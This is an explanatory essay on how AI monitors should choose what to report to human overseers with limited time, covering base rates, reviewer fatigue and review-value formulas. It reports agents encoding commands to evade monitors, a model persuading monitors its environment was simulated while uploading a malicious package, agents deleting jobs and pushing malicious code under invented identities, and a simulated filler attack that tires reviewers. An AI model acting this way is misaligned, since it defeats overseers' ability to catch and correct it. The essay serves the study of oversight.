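# What an AI monitor should tell a human overseer when attention is limited

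## What does an AI monitor do, and why can it not report everything?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files. Companies give agents work that can go on for hours with nobody watching, and each job produces a transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers use a monitor, a second automated system that is usually also an AI model, to read them first. The monitor selects which transcripts to bring to the attention of a human overseer and sends the overseer reports, each covering one case or one period. The overseer reads the reports and can act on them, for instance by stopping an agent, revoking its access or undoing its work.

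A monitor has to leave almost everything it reads out of its reports, because the overseer has limited time. The overseer cannot act on what a report leaves out, and often cannot tell that anything is missing.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models at the time. It received the whole transcript, including the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out for itself before it acts. It covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the system passed more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It caught, among other things, agents that encoded their commands to get around monitors and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet.

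In about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of transcripts. Around 1,000 led to an alert of moderate severity, and none to an alert at the highest level. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 transcripts, or six or seven a day, which a small team can read carefully. But nobody can tell from this count how many transcripts were harmful, so it could mean that the agents mostly behaved well or that the monitor missed most of the harm.

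### One case, from transcript to response

Suppose a company tells an agent to move a customer database to a new server overnight. The agent moves the database in 412 steps and reports success. But at step 231, it opened a backup with a credential (a stored password or key) that nobody had given it and that it had found in a settings file. The agent doesn't mention the backup or the credential in its final message.

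This may be harmless. Perhaps the agent needed the backup to check its work, and the owner would have granted access if asked. Or perhaps someone deliberately kept the backup from the agent. The transcript alone may not be enough to tell which.

A monitor can only check the transcripts it receives, and some never reach it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitored different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates, according to a summary of its risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The monitors covered every output from some common agent set-ups, 25% of the consequential actions in another group, and 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools. At the 0.2% rate, the database job would have about one chance in 500 of being monitored. The summary also describes an unmonitored agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing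 cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

If the transcript does reach the monitor, the monitor reads all 412 steps and may flag the transcript or an action in it, which means marking it as suspicious. Step 231 is a reasonable candidate because the credential appears nowhere in the agent's instructions. Monitors can miss more serious actions than this one. After a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository during a test, Anthropic ran new monitors over the record and found that they would not have caught the upload. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning persuaded the monitors too.

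A flag doesn't go straight to a person. Further automated filters look at the flagged transcripts and throw out those that seem to be false alarms, meaning flags on cases that turn out to be harmless. At Anthropic about 50 transcripts a week were left for researchers to read by hand after this stage. A filter could easily drop the database case: the agent had permission to work on the database, and a backup of a database looks like part of the job. How often filters discard real trouble is hard for outsiders to know. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag constructed transcripts with known harmful behaviour, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reader. (GovAI recommends that companies publish this second number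 as well.)

Escalating a case means sending it to a human for a decision. Suppose the monitor escalates step 231. The overseer reads the report, perhaps opens the transcript, and judges whether the agent did something wrong. Reviewers sometimes dismiss real problems at this point too. Anthropic's staff found that reviewers had dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn) as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Those warnings were about environments, not transcripts, but anyone who reviews flags can make the same mistake.

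The overseer then responds, and might change the key, ask the backup's owner whether anything is wrong, rewrite the agent's instructions, or close the case. By then the backup has been open for hours. Most of the monitoring described so far is what GovAI calls offline, meaning that it happens after the agent has acted. Some systems step in earlier. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic introduced a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to detect agents trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. That works for a boundary that an agent should never cross during a test, but opening a backup during a database move is much harder to rule out in advance.

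### The arithmetic of rare events

A monitor cannot skip these filters and pass on everything it finds suspicious for people to sort out, because even a monitor that is right nearly all the time would flag more than they could review.

Suppose that agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day and that 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, is then 0.01%. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. A day's work comes out like this, in round numbers:

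| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,009 flags, 9 mark harmful cases. Reading every flag would take about 101 hours at six minutes each, and one reviewer with eight hours can read only 80. This limit is the reviewer's attention budget, which is the fixed amount of time an overseer has for review in a given period, or the number of cases they can review properly in that time. A reviewer who picked 80 flags at random would find an average of 0.7 of the nine harmful cases, and would find none on nearly half of all days.

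Six minutes is not much time, either. For the 412-step database job, it allows less than a second per step, so in practice the reviewer reads what the monitor wrote about the transcript and checks a few places in it. Six minutes is also only an average, and a tired reviewer probably gives the eightieth case less care than the first.

The general rule is short. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are real is

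$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

With $b$ at one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Making the monitor catch every harmful case ($d = 1$) therefore raises the share of real flags only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting false alarms helps much more. If $f$ falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the queue shrinks to about 109 flags, of which 8% are real, but reading them still takes nearly eleven hours. To fit the queue into one reviewer's day, $f$ has to fall to about 0.07%, and even then 71 of the 80 flags are false alarms. This assumes the monitor still catches nine out of ten harmful cases. If the developers lower $f$ only by raising the same monitor's threshold for flagging, it will usually miss some of those nine.

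Computer security ran into this problem long before AI agents did. Axelsson showed about two decades ago that when real intrusions are rare, most alarms from even a very accurate detector are false. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams change their detection rules, all later research on coping with alerts is a response to that result. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), pairs the result with a measurement from one large organisation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

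Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained more than 115 million network alerts for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* The security team of an American supercomputing centre had received them between 2018 and 2022. The team had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even at the low end, that is more than 2,600 a day for each person, although from 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of them.

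In the invented example, 0.01% is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, and about 0.9% of flags are real. At the supercomputing centre, 0.01% is the share of alerts that are real, so real alerts were about ninety times rarer there than real flags are in the example. The real alerts were not all separate attacks, since a single break-in in November 2021 set off more than a thousand of them. The centre also ran an unusually open network, where friendly and hostile connections can come from anywhere, and Yang and colleagues do not expect their numbers to hold for every organisation. Still, nothing in their data suggests that the invented example is too pessimistic.

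The content of the other alerts matters as much for AI monitoring. Some 27% concerned failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the detection rule matched exactly what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate business reason. A better detector of the same kind would still raise these. The database case could well be a benign trigger. The flag "agent used a credential it was not given" is accurate, but whether it is a false alarm depends on what the owner of the backup would say. Despite their number, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 true attacks that the researchers examined for the period.

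AI developers already have more transcripts than people can read. When Anthropic searched its records in 2026 for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass, which looked for signs of internet access, narrowed these to 9.2 million. Reading those at six minutes each would take one person about 460 years of full-time work, so the company had Claude review them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of records that included one of the four incidents.

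More reviewers would help, but the number needed grows with the agents' output, and the work is skilled. In the invented example, thirteen people could read every flag, which a large company can afford. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. When a monitor flags a possible breach of the rules, someone has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking and practice in sorting alerts. Storing and processing a record of every step also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest watching high-stakes uses closely and the rest lightly. This is sensible, but a monitor on the high-stakes uses still has the same problem on a smaller scale.

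### Why people still review cases

People can read only a little, but an incident in late July 2026 is a good reason to hesitate before leaving them out and letting the monitor decide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious attempt, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. One of the project's maintainers, who had no part in the test, looked at the code and refused it.

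On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading through the agent's activity within minutes and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The agents' activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, and has since begun to introduce one. It found no real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

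These cases are strong evidence for human review in general, but weaker evidence for review by an overseer with a queue. The maintainer had to judge a particular piece of code in a project they knew, and the institute's staff had an alarm that pointed to one machine. An overseer with 1,009 flags has neither advantage unless the monitor provides it.

### Which cases, what to say, and when

A monitor that reports to a person with limited time must decide which cases to raise, what to say about each, and when to say it. It can get one of these decisions right and another badly wrong, though people who design monitors tend to discuss them together as a matter of accuracy.

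In the database case, the monitor first has to decide whether step 231 should take one of the day's 80 places when there are about a thousand other flags. If it should, the monitor then has to choose the wording. "Database move completed in 412 steps, with one unusual file access" is true, but most overseers would read it and move on. "At step 231 the agent opened a customer backup with a credential that nobody had given it" takes a few seconds longer to read and is likely to make the overseer call someone. The monitor also has to decide when to send the report. Sending it at step 231 gives the overseer a chance to stop the agent, but may wake someone at night for a harmless shortcut. Holding it for a morning summary avoids disturbing anyone, but by then it is too late to prevent any harm.

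The decisions also use up the same hours of the overseer's time. The overseer can deal with 160 cases a day if each report takes three minutes to review, but only 40 if each takes twelve, so a monitor that explains every case fully has to raise fewer of them.

People who write audio description, known as describers, have worked under a similar constraint for decades. Audio description is narration of what is visible in a film, programme or play, spoken in the gaps between dialogue for blind and partially sighted audiences. Suppose a woman crosses a room, glances at a photograph and slips a key into her coat in the three seconds between two lines of dialogue. The describer can't fit all of that in. A listener who hears about the photograph but not the key can't check the picture, and won't know about the key until it matters to the plot. Describers have had to develop rules for such choices,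 and researchers have studied how audiences respond to the results.

Applying this to AI monitoring is an argument by analogy, and the two cases differ in important ways. A describer can watch the whole film before writing, and so knows that the key will be important, whereas a monitor reporting at step 231 has no information about step 232. Some agents have also tried to get around their monitors, a problem describers don't face with films. And an overseer can check the transcript, at least for a few cases a day, while a blind viewer can't check the screen. Practices that work for film audiences can suggest what to try with overseers, but only tests with overseers can show whether they work there too.

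## How much reviewing can one person do well?

The previous section's figure of 80 cases a day came from dividing eight hours by six minutes, which assumes every review is equally good. If people get worse as the day goes on, they can review fewer than 80 cases well. An overseer whose monitor sends enough flags to fill the day could then miss more harm than one whose monitor sends half as many.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

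Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a small simulation of this problem. A monitor gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate, which is the share of actions that the person has to review. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance that they recognise a dangerous action when they see one, depends on how much they have reviewed already:

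$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\ 1 - \text{slope} \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of cases already reviewed and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number of cases they can review before their judgement gets worse. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and $r_{\min}$ at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case. They catch 60% of dangerous actions after 45 cases and 20% after 65, and stay at 20% however many more they review.

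Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files, and deliberately included many hard ones. Turan labeled 83 of them dangerous enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked outright. A dangerous action could get through if either the monitor let it run or the monitor escalated it and the tired reviewer approved it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at the best rate | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
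|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, then, escalating everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, and escalating 64% lets through about 35.

As a monitor escalates more actions, the amount of danger that gets through falls at first, reaches a minimum, and then climbs. When the monitor escalates almost nothing, the reviewer is fresh but most of the danger never reaches them, so each extra escalation helps, even though it pushes every later case one place back in the queue. As the threshold falls, the monitor adds actions that it scored as low risk. More and more of these are harmless, so reviewing them gains nothing but tires the reviewer just as much. For example, if the monitor escalates everything, the reviewer has already seen 59 cases when a dangerous action comes 60th in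 the stream, and has a 32% chance of catching it. If the monitor has escalated 64% of the earlier actions, the reviewer has seen about 38 cases and has a 74% chance.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind a run of harmless filler. Turan simulated this attack with one malicious action. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 pieces of filler got the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated only 26%, the reviewer didn't tire until there were about 100 pieces of filler. With enough filler, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy, so escalating less forces the attacker to use more filler but doesn't prevent the attack.

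These results all depend on fatigue that Turan assumed and simulated rather than measured in people. The U-shaped curve follows directly from the fatigue formula, as Turan acknowledges. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, and it leaves out rest, so the reviewer never recovers. The percentages are high partly because the monitor was bad at telling safe actions from dangerous ones in this difficult set. Which actions counted as dangerous was also debatable. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three personas, the cautious persona marked 45 of them as safe and the pragmatic one marked 87.

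There are fewer measurements of the decline than one might expect from how often alert fatigue is discussed. Ndichu and colleagues include a fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift in their formal definition of alert fatigue in security teams, but the evidence they cite for it is mostly self-reports from analysts and practitioners.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Much of the recent evidence on human reviewers comes from users of coding agents that ask permission before running a command or changing a file. These users answer requests from their own agent rather than read a monitor's reports about many agents. But like an overseer, they make the same kind of decision over and over, mostly about harmless actions.

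Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine. Finding out whether users read the prompts requires slipping in a request they should refuse.

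Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission prompts would refuse a dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

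The fall is in the direction Turan assumed. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. Anthropic was using the result to justify a product change, a mode that replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, it missed 17%, and Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

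Even with these reservations, how well people review at the start matters more than how quickly they get worse. Turan's reviewer begins the day at 100%, while these testers began at about 17%. If 17% is close to typical for people clicking through prompts, keeping the queue short helps very little, and most of the possible improvement would come from getting people to review the first case properly.

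Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully check most or all of the code their agents write were nearly as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% against 67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so than those who did not (70% against 43%). This may be because heavier users both hear of more problems and get more approval prompts, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how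 much and how long people had used agents.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture among 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to "click something" every ten seconds.

Many users turn permission requests off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users grant more freedom.

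People review badly partly because of the requests they are given. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and weak user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little to judge by. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

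### Checking hard and still missing the fault

An overseer with six minutes per case should do better than one clicking quickly through prompts. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

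Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but their confidence hardly varied. Of the 43 failed attempts with a confidence rating, 34 were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. An overseer's confidence in a review is therefore poor evidence that it went well, and asking overseers how many cases they can handle is probably a poor way to find out.

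Very few of the misses came from laziness. In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often it was the wrong check. In 23 attempts they did something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look over its own code. In another five they tested a sensible risk that was unrelated to the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund exposes the fault, because the total should be zero, while testing it with a cancelled charge looks thorough but passes. In five attempts, people produced evidence that showed the defect but did not see what it meant.

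People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks where they spotted the problem and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them spot it, but some must have gone on repairs, and both figures include the time spent getting the agent to write the code. Still, six minutes per case looks too short when the fault isn't obvious.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had done. Practice and feedback apparently mattered more than fatigue over these six tasks, though a day's queue would be far longer. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that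 second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Interviews with developers show where some of these habits come from. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits on what it could touch, writing standing instructions, and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, partly because they tended to hand over small tasks that finished quickly.

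Many of the developers relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the result. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries and looked for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent, including one developer who had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Others were much stricter, and one read and approved every line of any serious work.

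Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible amount of material. That seems fair, but someone who trusts passing tests would miss the silent defects in the 36-person experiment. The interviews also date from the summer of 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Agents now take on much longer jobs, so a glance at the plan covers much less of what they did.

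### Rare targets and too many alarms

Turan's formula also leaves out the effect on overseers of reading mostly harmless material. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this effect in a simpler setting in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they stopped looking sooner and missed 30%.

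In the previous section's example, about 0.9% of flags were real, which is close to the harder of these two conditions. Searching a picture for a few seconds is very different from reading about a database migration, so the 30% figure doesn't carry over, but overseers probably also miss more real cases when those cases are rarer. If so, cutting false alarms helps both by shortening the queue and by making real cases less rare within it. In later work, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the misses by giving people short bursts of images with many targets, along with feedback. The improvement resembles the brief recovery after a visible failure in the coding experiment.

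Doctors have worked with automated warnings for decades, for example when they prescribe two drugs that interact. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were medically reasonable, so the rates are ambiguous in the same way as the 97% approval rate for coding agents. Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined possible causes by following 112 primary-care clinicians. For each additional reminder in the same patient visit, the clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the researchers found no sign that a heavy workload in itself affected acceptance, or that clinicians gradually responded less to a newly introduced alert. These results support the idea in Turan's model that each extra alert does some harm, but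 they suggest that much of the harm comes from repetition, and the model's formula counts a repeat the same as a new kind of case.

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have gone further and set limits. Two widely used documents are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. In both, the acceptable average for one operator is about one alarm every ten minutes. The maximum manageable average in ISA-18.2 is roughly two every ten minutes, and more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. Over an eight-hour shift, the acceptable and maximum averages come to 48 and 96 alarms, so an overseer with 80 flags a day would be well above the acceptable level and not far below the maximum.

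Even that comparison makes the overseer's position look better than it is. In these industries an alarm is supposed to mean that the operator has to do something, and engineers are expected to remove alarms that don't. A queue in which 99% of the flags need no action would fail that standard however slowly they arrived. The limits on alarm rates also come largely from industry experience with how many alarms operators can respond to, and a company can't use them to work out how much harm a person will recognise at a given rate.

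### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

The effects described so far develop within hours, when a reviewer sees too many cases in one session and too few of them are real problems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing also does slower damage, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a good overseer must know the work, understand what the agent is currently doing, and be alert enough to notice when something is off. When an agent does the work, the person loses the practice that built their knowledge and, as a spectator, loses track of the details. The better the agent gets, the less often the person has to step in, and the less prepared they are when they must. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback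 loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that are easy to approve without thinking.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, make a related point from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people relax and failures become harder to notice. (Passi is also an author of the interview study and of the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so these are not three independent voices.)

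The evidence for lasting damage is thinner than the evidence for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older kinds of automation, a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and developers' complaints about their work. They do not cite a study that measured the same overseers of AI agents before and after months on the job, and they present the feedback loop as a risk. In the 36-person experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, so skill clearly mattered, and oversight will suffer if agents erode it. But participants with more experience of agents did neither better nor worse than those with less, so there was no sign of such erosion. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

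One reply is that people would review well if current designs sent them fewer, better-chosen requests. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something different, but it does mean that they read the plan. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect the exact changes an agent made to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action without careful review.

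Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this. Their proposals include letting agents do low-risk work without asking, grouping related actions into one review, and having software check whatever doesn't need judgement. But they argue that this is not enough, because a better interface will not help a reviewer who lacks the expertise to judge the case or who has been reviewing for six hours. They also want reviewers to have breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly practise doing the work without AI.

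The way requests are reduced also matters. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The last approach blocked the least overreach, although it should have saved attention for the important decisions. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach that took place.

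On balance, fewer requests would help, but less than the reply claims. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and participants in the coding experiment missed most silent defects with only six tasks to do. A short queue gives people time to review properly, but they still need to know what to check. It also doesn't improve their skills, which may decline if they see too few cases to stay in practice.

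Nobody has measured $C$ for people who oversee AI agents, and it surely varies with the person and the kind of case. A company could estimate it for its own staff by placing known harmful cases at different points in the day's queue and recording which ones the reviewers catch. Until it does, the company knows only that a reviewer can open 80 cases a day, not how many they can review well.

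## Which cases should reach the overseer first?

Sorting an overseer's queue by suspicion alone ignores how much harm each case could do and how long it takes to check. It can put a minor case that takes a long time to check ahead of a less suspicious one that turns out to be a disaster the overseer could have stopped in ten minutes.

It makes more sense to treat the queue as a budget problem, and to pick the cases whose review prevents the most expected loss in the minutes available. The value of reviewing one case is

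$$v = p \times L \times h$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the case involves real harm, $L$ is the size of the loss if it does, and $h$ is the chance that a review changes the outcome. Dividing $v$ by the minutes the review takes gives the review's value per minute.

Suppose an overseer has 30 minutes and five alerts, and $h$ is 0.5 for all of them. The losses are in arbitrary units.

| Case | What the monitor noticed | Chance of harm | Loss | Minutes | Value of review | Value per minute |
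|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An agent skipped the required tests | 0.90 | 10 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.30 |
| B | An agent is preparing to email customer records to an outsider | 0.20 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| C | An agent switched off a nightly backup | 0.60 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |
| D | A second alert about the same nightly backup | 0.60 | 20 | 5 | 0 after C | 0 after C |
| E | An agent opened a customer backup with a credential nobody gave it | 0.05 | 400 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |

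A monitor that sorts by suspicion sends A, C and D. Reviewing them takes 25 minutes, leaves too little time for another case, and prevents 10.5 units of loss on average. A monitor that removes the duplicate and sorts by value per minute sends C, B and E. Reviewing those takes exactly 30 minutes and prevents 26 units on average.

The better queue contains fewer real problems, 0.85 on average against 1.5 in the queue sorted by suspicion, and E will turn out to be harmless 19 times in 20. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so a queue like this may make the overseer a worse reviewer. Telling overseers why they keep getting unlikely cases would probably help. The company still has to deal with A, perhaps by having software reject any code whose tests were skipped.

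### Reviews that change nothing

The example uses the same $h$ for every case, which is unrealistic because some problems are much harder to spot than others. For a review to change the outcome, the overseer has to recognise the harm, respond correctly, and do so in time. If the chances of these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, $h$ is about 0.5. If $h$ were instead 0.75 for A and 0.08 for E, as it was for the easiest and hardest tasks in the earlier coding experiment, reviewing A would prevent 6.75 units and reviewing E only 1.6, so A should take E's place.

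A review can also be worth nothing when the overseer learns a lot from it. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, make this precise. Let $a_0$ be the action that the company would take without a review, and let $U(a \mid s)$ be the expected result of action $a$ once the reviewer has reported finding $s$. The value of asking the reviewer is then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a U(a \mid s) - U(a_0 \mid s)\right]$$

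The value of a review is the average gain from switching to whichever action looks best afterward. If no possible finding would make the company switch, the value is zero.

For example, suppose that changing a key costs $1 and prevents a $100 loss if the key was stolen. Changing it is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 1%. If the monitor estimates the chance at 20%, and reading the transcript could lower that to 5% at most, the overseer should change the key either way. The monitor can recommend the change without asking the overseer to read the transcript, which leaves that time for another case.

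Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using a computer model and the past readings of five radiologists. They compared several ways to choose which images a radiologist should check. When missed disease and false alarms were counted as equally bad and radiologists could check 20% of the images, ranking by the value of review gained about 16 extra correct decisions per 100 images. Ranking by the model's uncertainty gained 14, ranking by how much information the radiologist was likely to add gained 9, and choosing at random gained 8.

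When a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a missed disease, none of the rankings helped much, because the radiologists' findings almost never changed the best decision. Even among the tenth of images where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, 97% of reviews had an estimated value of zero. The radiologists and images were the same as before, so the difference came entirely from the change in how errors were weighted. The researchers used recorded readings and assumed that someone would act on each one correctly, which a real overseer may not do.

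In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a formula almost identical to the one above. It multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily someone can correct it and by its impact, then divides by the cost of review. They took 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, and allowed 144 to be reviewed. Nearly all the reviewed answers were wrong, whether they were chosen by risk alone or by the formula. But only about 43 of the wrong answers chosen by risk could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 of those chosen by the formula.

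This result is weaker than it looks because no human took part in the review, and a fixed rule determined which answers were fixable. The researchers also rated by hand how correctable each type of error was, and the advantage disappeared when they raised all the ratings by 0.2. More worryingly, the value ranking left more of the serious errors in place. The severity-weighted share of error that went unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%. In the run that Park and colleagues broke down by error type, all 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding went unreviewed.

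An AI monitor using the same formula could fill the queue with problems that are easy to fix. A case with a large loss and a low $h$ may need a specialist or an hour of someone's time. The monitor should present that extra help as a separate option, with its own $h$ and the staff time required, before moving the case down the list.

### Duplicates and diminishing returns

In the five-case example, removing the duplicate matters as much as using the right formula. If a monitor sorts by value per minute but treats D as a new event, it sends C, D and B. That leaves ten minutes, too few to review A or E, and the reviews prevent only 16 units.

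The mistake is to give each alert a fixed value and add the values up. A better measure is coverage, which counts each event once however many alerts point to it. Coverage has diminishing returns: a case adds less when the overseer has already reviewed similar ones. Formally, if $f(S)$ is the loss prevented by reviewing a set of cases $S$, and $T$ is a larger set that contains $S$, then for any new case $x$

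$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \ \geq\ f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T)$$

The value of a set of cases can be scored with a submodular function, in which a case adds less when the overseer has already seen similar ones. The function discounts partial overlaps as well as exact duplicates. Suppose a change to a settings file leads forty agents to take the same shortcut. The overseer learns most of what there is to learn from the first transcript, a little more from the second, and almost nothing from the fortieth.

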